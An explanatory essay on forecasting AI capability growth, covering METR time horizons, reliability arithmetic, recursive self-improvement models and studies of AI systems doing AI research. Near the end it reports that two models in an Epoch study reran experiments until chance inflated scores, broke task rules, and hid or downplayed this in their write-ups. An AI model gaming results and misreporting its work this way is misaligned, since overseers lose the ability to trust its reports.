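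The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates with 228 tasks instead of 170. The estimated long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In the revised estimates, GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had one of 5 hours 20 minutes.

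All the trends are exponential, but they give very different forecasts. The table extends each trend from Opus 4.5 to a working month of 167 hours.

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon reaches one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

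*METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Companies could expand reinforcement learning quickly because it initially used a small share of their compute. The post therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share became sizeable.

### Why small gains in reliability lengthen tasks

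A simple model explains how the horizon can grow so fast while accuracy barely changes. Suppose a task has n steps, the AI gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. It completes the task with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the longest task it can expect to complete half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

When mistakes are rare, this is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

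| Steps done correctly | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 steps | 2.1 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point of accuracy and makes the tasks ten times longer.

The horizon grows exponentially only if the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals. If accuracy rose by a fixed number of percentage points each year, the horizon would grow faster than exponentially. A model whose error rate starts at 1% and falls by 0.1 percentage points a year would manage 69 steps at first, 138 after five years and 693 after nine, and would have no limit after ten. METR tested a hyperbolic curve like this on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better.

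Errors on these tasks must also have fallen far faster than the loss does under Kaplan's law. If the error rate fell only as the 20th root of compute, doubling the horizon would take a million times as much compute. But *METR Time Horizons* cites a finding by Whitfill and colleagues that compute and horizons both grew three- to fourfold a year. The difficulty curve was therefore close to D(x) = x when measured by task length, but close to x²⁰ when measured by 1/loss. Better algorithms also lengthened the horizon, so the curve for compute alone would have been steeper than D(x) = x.

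The model assumes that every step is equally risky and that errors are independent. METR's results contradict this. With independent errors, the 80% horizon should be 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but the 2025 paper found it roughly five times shorter. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third. If each attempt had been a coin toss, only about 3% of those tasks would have given the same result six times in a row. Success therefore depends largely on which task the AI model gets, and one that lacks a necessary skill will fail at a short task too.

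Real agents also recover from mistakes, for example by testing their code and repairing it. If an agent catches 90% of its errors, only the other 10% are fatal. Learning to catch 95% would double the length of the tasks it can complete, even if it made errors just as often.

These results show that high reliability is a much harder target than the 50% figure suggests. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, then on METR's curve the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. If 2% of the tasks at every length were broken, no model could score 99% at any length.

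In the simple model, the horizon becomes infinite when p reaches 1. Like an infinite time between failures, this would mean only perfect reliability at one kind of step. A pocket calculator, for example, can add a column of any length without error but can't write a letter. The horizon can also become infinite without perfect reliability if a forecaster uses people as the benchmark. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so the forecaster could define the horizon as the task length at which a model and a person are equally likely to succeed. The discussion around *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concerns a model whose success rate falls with task length no faster than a person's. The two curves may then never cross, so the model could have an infinite horizon even if it fails most year-long tasks, as long as people fail them just as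 often.

### How good are the latest estimates?

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. At the pace since 2023, that error would shift a forecast date by about five months. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, because the measured times for those tasks would be too short. Only METR has the data to check this.

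Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of human time aren't equally hard for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rapid growth since 2023 doesn't seem to be explained by the best models passing through this easy stretch, because growth sped up after they left it. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, the horizon doubled about every six months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, it doubled in less than four months.

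Since early 2026, the main problem has been a shortage of long tasks. METR's enlarged set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had been timed completing only five of them, so the other lengths are estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the pace since 2023, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take 16 months. Much of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects every model, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any single estimate. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

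A small set of tasks also makes the measure easier to influence. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the results for two-to-four-hour tasks depended on a handful of examples, many of them cybersecurity contests. A company could have lengthened its model's measured horizon by training on such contests, without making the model better at other work.

METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress was still exponential on some tasks that a computer can check, but that models did worse where the work needed judgment. METR's staff found none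 of the AI-designed evaluations useful. They rated newer models' designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but a doubling time can't be calculated from two such grades.

### Test scores and a combined index

An ordinary test score follows an S-shaped curve even if the underlying ability rises steadily. Suppose ability goes up by two units a year and the odds of a correct answer are e^(ability − difficulty). A model that starts four units below the test's difficulty scores 2%, and its successors over the next four years score 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Progress seems to speed up and then stall, though ability rises by the same amount each year.

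Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many tests of different difficulty, so that when models saturate one test, harder ones can still measure progress. It places models and tests on one scale, and a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. The scale works much like Elo ratings, so a linear rise in the index means exponential growth in the odds of success on a given test.

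The index also helps to check whether the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 comes only from METR's choice of software tasks. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the index began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, roughly when growth in time horizons sped up. This agreement strengthens the evidence for faster progress, but companies train their models heavily on mathematics and coding, which affects both measures.

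The slowdown that the same post expected had not appeared at Anthropic by October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal version of the index and found that progress over the previous year had been about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Data from the public models alone could also fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos model, with no lasting change in pace. When dprkay (2026) redrew the chart with the internal models in *dprkay's Shortform*, a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted well. It is hard to distinguish a one-off jump from a steeper slope with only a year of data.

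Forecasters sometimes convert the index back into time horizons to extend METR's chart beyond 16 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such conversions with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times longer than those in Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

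Some of the gap is to be expected, because METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. The models it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic check graded it. Naam also discusses the objection that some real requests may be impossible. If a fifth of them were, no model could succeed on more than 80%, however short the tasks. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would follow the same trend with a delay of a little under two years, because 33-fold is about five doublings at the pace since 2023. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would mean that real work follows a slower trend. A slower trend would matter far more than a delay, but his evidence of widening at OpenAI covers only June to October 2026.

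### What does a longer task cost?

METR's chart plots horizons against release dates and leaves out the cost of running a model on each task. Ord has asked whether the costs of AI agents are also rising exponentially. The results for o1 are a reason for concern because its accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the compute used, both in training and while answering. *METR Time Horizons* notes that if extra spending on each answer has driven recent progress, as Ord believes, growth should soon return to its pre-2024 pace.

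Longer tasks also cost more when people do them, so a rising cost per task isn't a bad sign by itself. A fairer measure is the cost per hour of human work replaced. If an agent takes the same number of steps for each human hour and every step costs the same, this measure stays constant as tasks get longer. But if the agent rereads the full record of its work at every step, and each step adds a page, it reads one page, then two, then three. A task of n steps then takes n(n + 1)/2 pages of reading, so a task twice as long costs about four times as much, and the cost per human hour about doubles.

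The outcome depends on how fast prices fall. Suppose the horizon grows sevenfold a year and efficiency improves threefold a year, as in Gundlach's estimate. If the cost per step is constant, the cost per human hour at the horizon falls by two-thirds every year. If the agent rereads everything at each step, that cost rises 2.3-fold a year. Most real systems probably fall somewhere in between, because agents can store or summarise what they have read. The threefold improvement is for a fixed level of quality, and the best models may not get cheaper so quickly. With full rereading, an agent that costs $5 per human hour today would cost more than a $100-an-hour engineer within four years, even though its horizon on METR's chart would keep growing at the same rate.

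## What happens when the growing capability improves itself?

In the cases so far, the input grew for reasons unrelated to the problem. Chips got faster whether or not anyone used them to search for a lock's combination. An AI system that does AI research is different, because each improvement changes how fast the next one arrives.

### The feedback equation

The speed of progress is still productivity divided by D′(x), the work that the next unit of progress takes. What changes is where productivity comes from. Let the level x be the amount of AI research a system does in a year, so that a system at level 2 does as much as two systems at level 1. Productivity is then x itself, and

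dx/dt = x / D′(x)

If D(x) = x^k, the next unit of progress takes k·x^(k−1) units of work, so

dx/dt = (1/k) · x^(2−k)

The power on the right is the feedback exponent, r, which measures how strongly current capability speeds its own growth. Here r = 2 − k.

Each doubling of the level takes 2^k times as much work as the one before, and the system now works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(k−1) times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

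| Total work D(x) | Feedback exponent | Second doubling | Third doubling | First ten doublings | Level in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 1.5 | 0.71 years | 0.5 years | 3.3 years | Infinite after 3.4 years |
| x | 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years | Exponential |
| x² | 0 | 2 years | 4 years | 1,023 years | Linear |
| x³ | −1 | 4 years | 16 years | 350,000 years | Square root of time |
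| e^x, from x = 1 | – | 4.8 years | 138 years | About 10⁴⁴¹ years | Roughly the logarithm of time |

In the first row the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 3.4 years. Growth is explosive in this sense whenever k is below 1. Nobody expects a real system to become infinite, so 3.4 years is only an upper limit on how long the equation can describe one.

Maxwell reaches the same dividing line without calculus in *Why AI may not foom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong ("foom" is slang for a sudden leap in self-improvement). Maxwell imagines listing all the possible improvements to an AI system, starting with those that bring the most benefit for the effort, and grouping them into tiers that each double the quality of its software. The doubling time stays constant only if each tier takes twice as much work as the last. Growth is slower than exponential if the work more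 than doubles, and faster if it less than doubles.

With D(x) = x², feedback alone brings only linear progress, as in Crawford's example of an economy that reinvests its output. Progress is faster if the system also runs on computing power C(t) that grows exponentially on its own. Then dx/dt = C(t)·x/(2x) = C(t)/2, so the level x grows at the same exponential rate as computing power. Without the feedback, it would grow at half that rate.

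### The case for an explosion

I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" he concluded. His argument gives a good reason to expect feedback, but it doesn't determine the feedback exponent. Each machine could design a better successor even if each doubling of capability took twice as long as the last, as in the x² row.

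The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, a premise he called the proportionality thesis. Maxwell reads this as the exponential case. Chalmers thought the true relation might be even stronger, because Alan Turing was only modestly more able than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designs nothing important.

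That example compares two designers who face the same problem, whereas a self-improving system faces a harder problem after every success. Turing's achievement doesn't show how much harder the problem becomes. Even if the thesis holds, the result depends on the growth rate. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold.

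The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky looked to human evolution for evidence about difficulty. Human brains are about three times as large as expected for a primate with a human body, and the prefrontal cortex is about six times as large. Yet people design things he calls a thousand times as neat as anything chimpanzees make. Natural selection works without insight into brain design and, he argues, its pressure was constant, so returns to better brains can't have been diminishing on the way to human intelligence. If constant effort brought constant gains, D(x) would equal x. Accelerating gains, which Yudkowsky thinks likely, would put k below 1, in the explosive range.

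Maxwell answers that hunter-gatherers don't design things a thousand times as neat as chimpanzees do. Much of the difference comes from education and accumulated knowledge, which natural selection didn't have to build into the brain. This is a strong reply, because without the thousandfold gain the evidence for such a shallow difficulty curve largely disappears. Maxwell also notes that evolution could improve many things at once, such as the number of neurons, the connections between them and the calories available from cooked food, while an AI system confined to its existing computers can improve only its software.

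Maxwell's own estimate of the pace is less convincing. Suppose that an AI system matches the world's AI researchers in 2080, after 80 years of work. It would then add a year of research each year, about 1.3% of the total, and would need almost 60 years to double the quality of its software. But measuring software quality in years of research assumes that 80 years produce only 80 times as much progress as one. By Epoch AI's estimate, algorithms now become three times as efficient every year. A system that only matched today's researchers would at first double its efficiency in under eight months.

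### Why it might not explode

Ed Felten applied his chess argument to Good's claim in the same CITP post. If designing machines is like chess, a machine's output as a designer grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence. With intelligence I, the equation is

dI/dt = log(I)

and after a long time T intelligence has grown to about T·log(T), which is barely faster than linear. Going from T = 100 to T = 1,000 raises it only about 15-fold. In terms of difficulty, D′(x) = x/log(x), so the curve is almost as steep as x².

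The result depends on whether a designer's output adds an absolute amount to intelligence, as Felten's equation assumes, or improves it by a percentage, as changes to chips usually do. If it is a percentage, the equation becomes dI/dt = I·log(I), so the logarithm of intelligence grows exponentially and intelligence itself grows doubly exponentially. The same observation about chess is therefore compatible with almost no acceleration and with enormous acceleration. Felten is still right that anyone who predicts an explosion has to explain why designing machines would have strong enough returns, which Good didn't do.

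Ramez Naam expects a mind of intelligence 2 to be more than twice as hard to create as a mind of intelligence 1. If difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, he argued, an AI system twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself (√2/2 ≈ 0.7).

This calculation assumes that a team with an intelligence of 1 can build a mind of intelligence 1. But in Naam's example, the team has built a mind of intelligence 2. By the square rule, that mind, with twice the team's ability and the same time and resources, should be able to build one of intelligence 2.8, 40% better than itself.

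The calculation also assumes that each designer starts from nothing. If D(x) = x², reaching level 2 took 4 units of work, and reaching level 4 takes 12 more. An AI system that does two units of work a year at level 2, and uses each improvement as soon as it finds it, reaches level 4 in four years. The next doubling takes eight. Naam is right that quadratic difficulty rules out an explosion if the stock of computers is fixed, but capability still rises in a straight line and never falls. He assumes fixed resources, and adding computers would make the line curve upwards.

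Thorstad bases his argument on the declining returns to research on drugs, crop yields and computer chips rather than on a specific curve. He argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because easy discoveries run out however good the researchers are. He grants one exception, which is that machines would not struggle as people do to keep up with a growing stock of knowledge. He adds that even a slow decline in returns becomes severe when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

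Diminishing returns of this kind don't rule out an explosion, though, as his chip example shows. Transistor density doubled about five times for every doubling of research effort. If chips had done the research themselves, in proportion to their density, each doubling of density would have doubled the research effort, when a fifth of a doubling was enough to double density again. Under the same assumption, growth in crop yields would have kept slowing, since doubling a yield took three to five doublings of research. Whether AI research is more like chips or crops therefore matters far more than whether its returns diminish.

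Thorstad's draft called the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion "implausible". The published version, Thorstad (2024), calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend.

### What the Jones equation implies

The Jones equation, dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β), has separate terms for the amount of research and its difficulty. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and A is their efficiency, meaning how much research they do with a given amount of computing power. If the computing power available for research is C, the amount of research labour is L = C·A. Substituting this gives

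dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, the feedback exponent is 1 + λ − β, so growth explodes only if λ is greater than β. Doubling A effectively doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies its progress by 2^λ. Doubling A also makes the next percentage improvement 2^β times harder.

This model describes an explosion in the amount of research labour more than in intelligence. In his paper for Forethought, Toby Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter.

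Some authors use r for the ratio λ/β instead of the feedback exponent. The two are easy to confuse because both have their threshold at 1, but away from it they generally differ. If λ is 1 and β is ½, the ratio is 2, the feedback exponent is 1.5, and the model becomes infinite after 3.4 times as long as the first doubling took. If λ is ¼ and β is ⅛, the ratio is still 2, but the feedback exponent is 1.125 and the model takes 12 times as long as its first doubling to become infinite. Smooth historical trends reveal only the ratio, so they can show whether the model becomes infinite but leave how soon very uncertain.

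*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ratio by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. It uses a threefold yearly increase for both, which gives a ratio of exactly 1. The paper also lists other published estimates of algorithmic progress, some of which would put the ratio above the threshold and others below it. The table keeps the paper's figure for research effort.

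| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (frontier models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 |

The estimates differ in what they cover. The lowest two cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while the highest two also cover later training and other improvements. Research effort is also uncertain, because AI companies publish little about how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

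People still do much of the research, so a ratio above 1 wouldn't be enough by itself. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much a better model has to raise research productivity. Gaining one point on Epoch's Capabilities Index takes roughly 15% better algorithms. If the ratio is 1, that improvement requires about 15% more research effort. Progress would speed up without extra people or computers only if a model one point better made research at least 15% more productive. From the speed-ups that engineers report, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents.

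By that calculation the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though they think it is strengthening. The margin is smaller than it looks, because the threshold depends on the assumed growth rates. If algorithms improve tenfold a year while research effort triples, the threshold drops to about 7%, and AI is already past it. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold, the threshold is 18%. The 9% is also a rough estimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported roughly four times for one of its models.

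Passing the threshold might also bring only a "growth spurt". An AI company's software has many parts, and AI may speed up research on only some of them. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Once AI systems have made the easy parts efficient, the parts they can't improve limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law.

### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

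With the equation dA/dt = c·A^r, growth is exponential only when r is exactly 1, and any larger value leads to infinity in finite time. Ord's paper, which Forethought published in August 2026, shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. To find when a model becomes infinite, add up the time it spends on each small increase in A:

T = ∫ dA / f(A)

where f(A) is the speed of improvement at level A, and the sum runs from the starting level to infinity. If f(A) = A², T is finite. If f(A) = A·log(A), growth still outruns every exponential, but T is infinite, so the level is finite at every date. Felten, in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, had also pointed out that growth can be faster than exponential without a literal singularity.

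Few functions lie in this gap, and Ord would consider it a minor point if not for a second result. Improvement happens in rounds, because an AI system has to design and train a successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so the level can't become infinite by any date, however large the gains are. Suppose each round adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million, but it stays finite. If it instead grew continuously at a rate equal to its square, it would reach infinity after one unit of time.

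The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 example shows why generation time matters. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. But suppose designing and making a faster chip always takes at least a month. The first five doublings take 46.5 months, and each one after that takes a full month. At the four-year mark, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start, and their speed continues to grow exponentially, doubling every month.

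Capability reaches infinity in finite time only if the rounds of improvement shorten fast enough for their total length to stay finite. Halving the length each time is enough, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are not, because their total grows without limit. If the rounds shorten fast enough, the size of the gains hardly matters, and even adding the same fixed amount each round leads to infinity.

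In practice, rounds of self-improvement vary greatly in length. An AI system can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but a better pretraining method takes months, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of improvements early. Ord thinks it plausible that growth would first speed up as AI takes over from people, then settle into a faster exponential once rounds can't get shorter, and finally level off. Growth like this could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would take a year.

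Ord also concludes that measurements over a limited range can't show whether an explosion will continue. The integral for T covers every level up to infinity, and slow improvement at one level can be offset by fast improvement at another. A measured feedback exponent above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but it describes only the levels already reached. For example, Thorstad recalls a 1960 model in which the accelerating growth of world population led to an infinite population by 2026. The curve had fitted history well, but growth then slowed.

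### How well do AI systems do AI research?

Two studies from October 2026 tested this directly, and their results differ sharply. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured experimental taste, which is how well models choose experiments and learn from them. The model being tested described each experiment in words. A second AI system, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results, so the tested model's score did not reflect its programming skill. Each of the eight tasks allowed 40 hours of computing on one H100, a common AI chip, and a maximum of 120 hours overall. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best human attempt on each task.

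The main result is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a certain score and the model needed 20 to reach the same score, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per run on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Among the best models at each date, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that (interval 1.7 to 5 months).

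Jaffe and Sherburn also scored each model's best submission on a scale from 0 for a deliberately weak solution to 1 for the expert's. The best score models could reach with 40 hours of computing doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration, even though models have recently become much quicker at reaching a given score. In the recent data, the compute multiplier doubled about five times for each doubling of the final score. A forecast of self-improvement therefore depends on which measure better represents what a company gains from an AI researcher.

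The tasks were also cleaner than most research, since the models could check their progress against a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop could be due to chance with so few tasks. The models were worse than the strongest people at judging whether a small gain was real. Early in their work, those experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

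None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. Most adjusted or combined known methods. But none of the human submissions contained one either, so the result reflects the limits of 40 hours on one chip as much as the limits of the models.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the other study, in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that paper's method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it slowed training. Adjusting for training time and excluding gains made by breaking the rules reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't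 improve performance.

Both models also overstated what they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. If people have to check every result, they lose some of the time that AI saves, and human checking becomes a bottleneck in the loop.

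Newer models had probably seen the human paper in their training data but still didn't match its result. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried this too but gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had difficulty carrying out a good idea as well as having one. Epoch's result covers only one invention, so we can't infer from it how often models would succeed across AI research, and it comes from one point in a period of fast progress.

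Neither study measured another skill, choosing which problems to work on. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared pairs of AI safety proposals. Fable 5 agreed with their preferences 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. Models improve unevenly across these skills, so fast progress in one doesn't mean the whole loop will progress as fast.

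### Is computing power the bottleneck?

Better AI researchers still need computers for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If ideas can't replace experiments, a company with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips would soon have a long queue of untested ideas.

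How far labour and computing can replace each other is unknown. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of the two, but their results were inconclusive. Experiments may also have to get larger as the models do, which complicates the question further.

Experimental taste is one way round the bottleneck, because a researcher who needs half as many chip-hours gets twice as much out of the same chips. In Jaffe and Sherburn's trend, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on Epoch's index since December 2025, which makes each unit of experimental computing about 15% more productive per point. They calculated that if the trend also held at the leading companies and AI ran the whole laboratory, it would be enough in Cunningham and colleagues' model for progress to sustain itself over most of the plausible range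 of the other estimates. If a third of research spending still went on people, it would be enough only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The probability that better taste alone would make research keep speeding up rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these naive extrapolations, which assume, among other things, that skills the study didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve equally fast.

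Thinking longer can also reduce the number of experiments needed, though the measured gain so far is modest. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its compute multiplier rose by 38% and the total cost by 53%. The confidence interval for the change in the multiplier ran from a 14% loss to a 118% gain. Accurate predictions would save more experiments, because nobody needs to run one whose result they already know. The best models have closed about half of the gap in accuracy between predicting that an earlier score will repeat and making the best prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it around October 2030.

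A better model also earns more revenue, which companies can spend on more chips to build a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues expect this second loop to be slower than the one through algorithms, and investors currently fund most of the spending. They suggest an easy way to learn how tight the bottleneck is by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both.

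## How should a forecaster use a growth rate when the difficulty is unknown?

The date formula for a fixed goal requires the total work, D. For many goals, such as a fusion reactor that can compete on price, nobody knows D even to within a factor of a thousand. A growth rate is still useful, but it gives a spread of probabilities over many years instead of a date.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

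In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt looks at problems that people need to solve only once and that don't closely resemble any they have solved before. Fusion is an example. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but anyone can estimate its cost because it means repeating a familiar task. He assumes that people solve a problem completely once their total work reaches its difficulty, D, and gain nothing before that. He calls the difficulty unknown if, roughly, no tenfold range of D deserves more than 30% of the probability.

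The simplest distribution that meets this condition is log-uniform. It makes every order of magnitude equally likely between a lowest plausible difficulty, D₁, and a highest, D₂. The chance that people have solved the problem by the time total work reaches W is then

ln(W/D₁) / ln(D₂/D₁)

so every doubling of total work adds the same chance of success. Logarithmic returns across many problems have the same form, but they describe how many problems researchers actually solve, while this formula describes what a forecaster should believe about one.

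Suppose D lies between 1,000 and a billion units, with each order of magnitude equally likely, and productivity starts at 1 unit a year and doubles every year. Total work passes 1,000 units after 9.4 years, so nobody can succeed before then. After that, each yearly doubling covers 0.3 orders of magnitude out of six, or 5% of the original probability. The chance that people have succeeded reaches 50% in year 19.4 and 100% in year 29.4. Productivity grows a millionfold over those twenty years, but at the outset the forecaster should consider success equally likely in each of them.

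As with a goal of known size, misjudging the difficulty matters less than misjudging the growth rate. If the upper limit were a trillion units instead of a billion, the yearly chance would fall from 5% to 3.3% and the last possible year would move from 29 to 39. If the limit stayed at a billion but productivity doubled only every two years, the yearly chance would be 2.5% from year 17 to year 57.

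*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), a follow-up essay by Cotton-Barratt, shows the same contrast using fusion. He supposes a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times what has been spent so far. If total spending grows 5% a year, that takes 94 years, and the chance of success is about 0.5% a year. At 20% growth it takes 25 years, and the chance is about 2% a year. If the same 50% chance instead required 10,000 times the spending so far, the yearly chances would only halve.

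### Years without success

If people have worked towards a goal for years without success, its difficulty D must be larger than the work done so far. Cotton-Barratt therefore removes the part of the distribution below that amount and scales up the rest to 100%. In the example, each year still covers the same width of the distribution, but less of it remains each time, so the chance of success in the next year rises.

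This assumes that the goal is possible. If the forecaster gives that a probability p at the start, every failure is also some evidence against it. With F for the share of the distribution that past work has ruled out, the chance of success in the next year is

0.05p / (1 − pF)

and the chance that anyone ever succeeds is p(1 − F)/(1 − pF). The table applies this to the example.

| Years without success | Next year, if surely possible | Next year, if p = 50% | Ever, if p = 50% |
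|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2% | 2.5% | 49% |
| 15 | 7.0% | 2.9% | 42% |
| 20 | 11% | 3.4% | 32% |
| 25 | 23% | 4.1% | 18% |
| 28 | 73% | 4.7% | 6% |

In the last two columns, success next year becomes more likely while eventual success becomes less likely. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes this pattern. For example, someone who has searched nine of ten drawers for lost keys has a better chance of finding them in the next drawer than they had with any earlier one, but the keys are probably somewhere else.

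The 73% depends entirely on the assumption that D can't exceed a billion, and few forecasters could defend such a sharp limit. A Pareto distribution has no upper limit. If difficulty follows one with exponent α, the chance that the next doubling of work succeeds is 1 − 2^(−α), however many doublings have failed. With α = 0.1, this chance is 6.7%.

Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen proposed a Pareto distribution for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. According to MIRI's *New Paper*, they applied it to the time until people have a clear idea of how much progress remains. If the time required follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, the chance of success in the next year is 9% after 10 years of failure and 2% after 50. If the work required follows a Pareto distribution instead, and the total work done doubles every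 year, the chance doesn't fall. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson therefore considers several inputs to AGI (years of effort, number of researchers and computing power) and adjusts for the failure to build it by the end of 2020.

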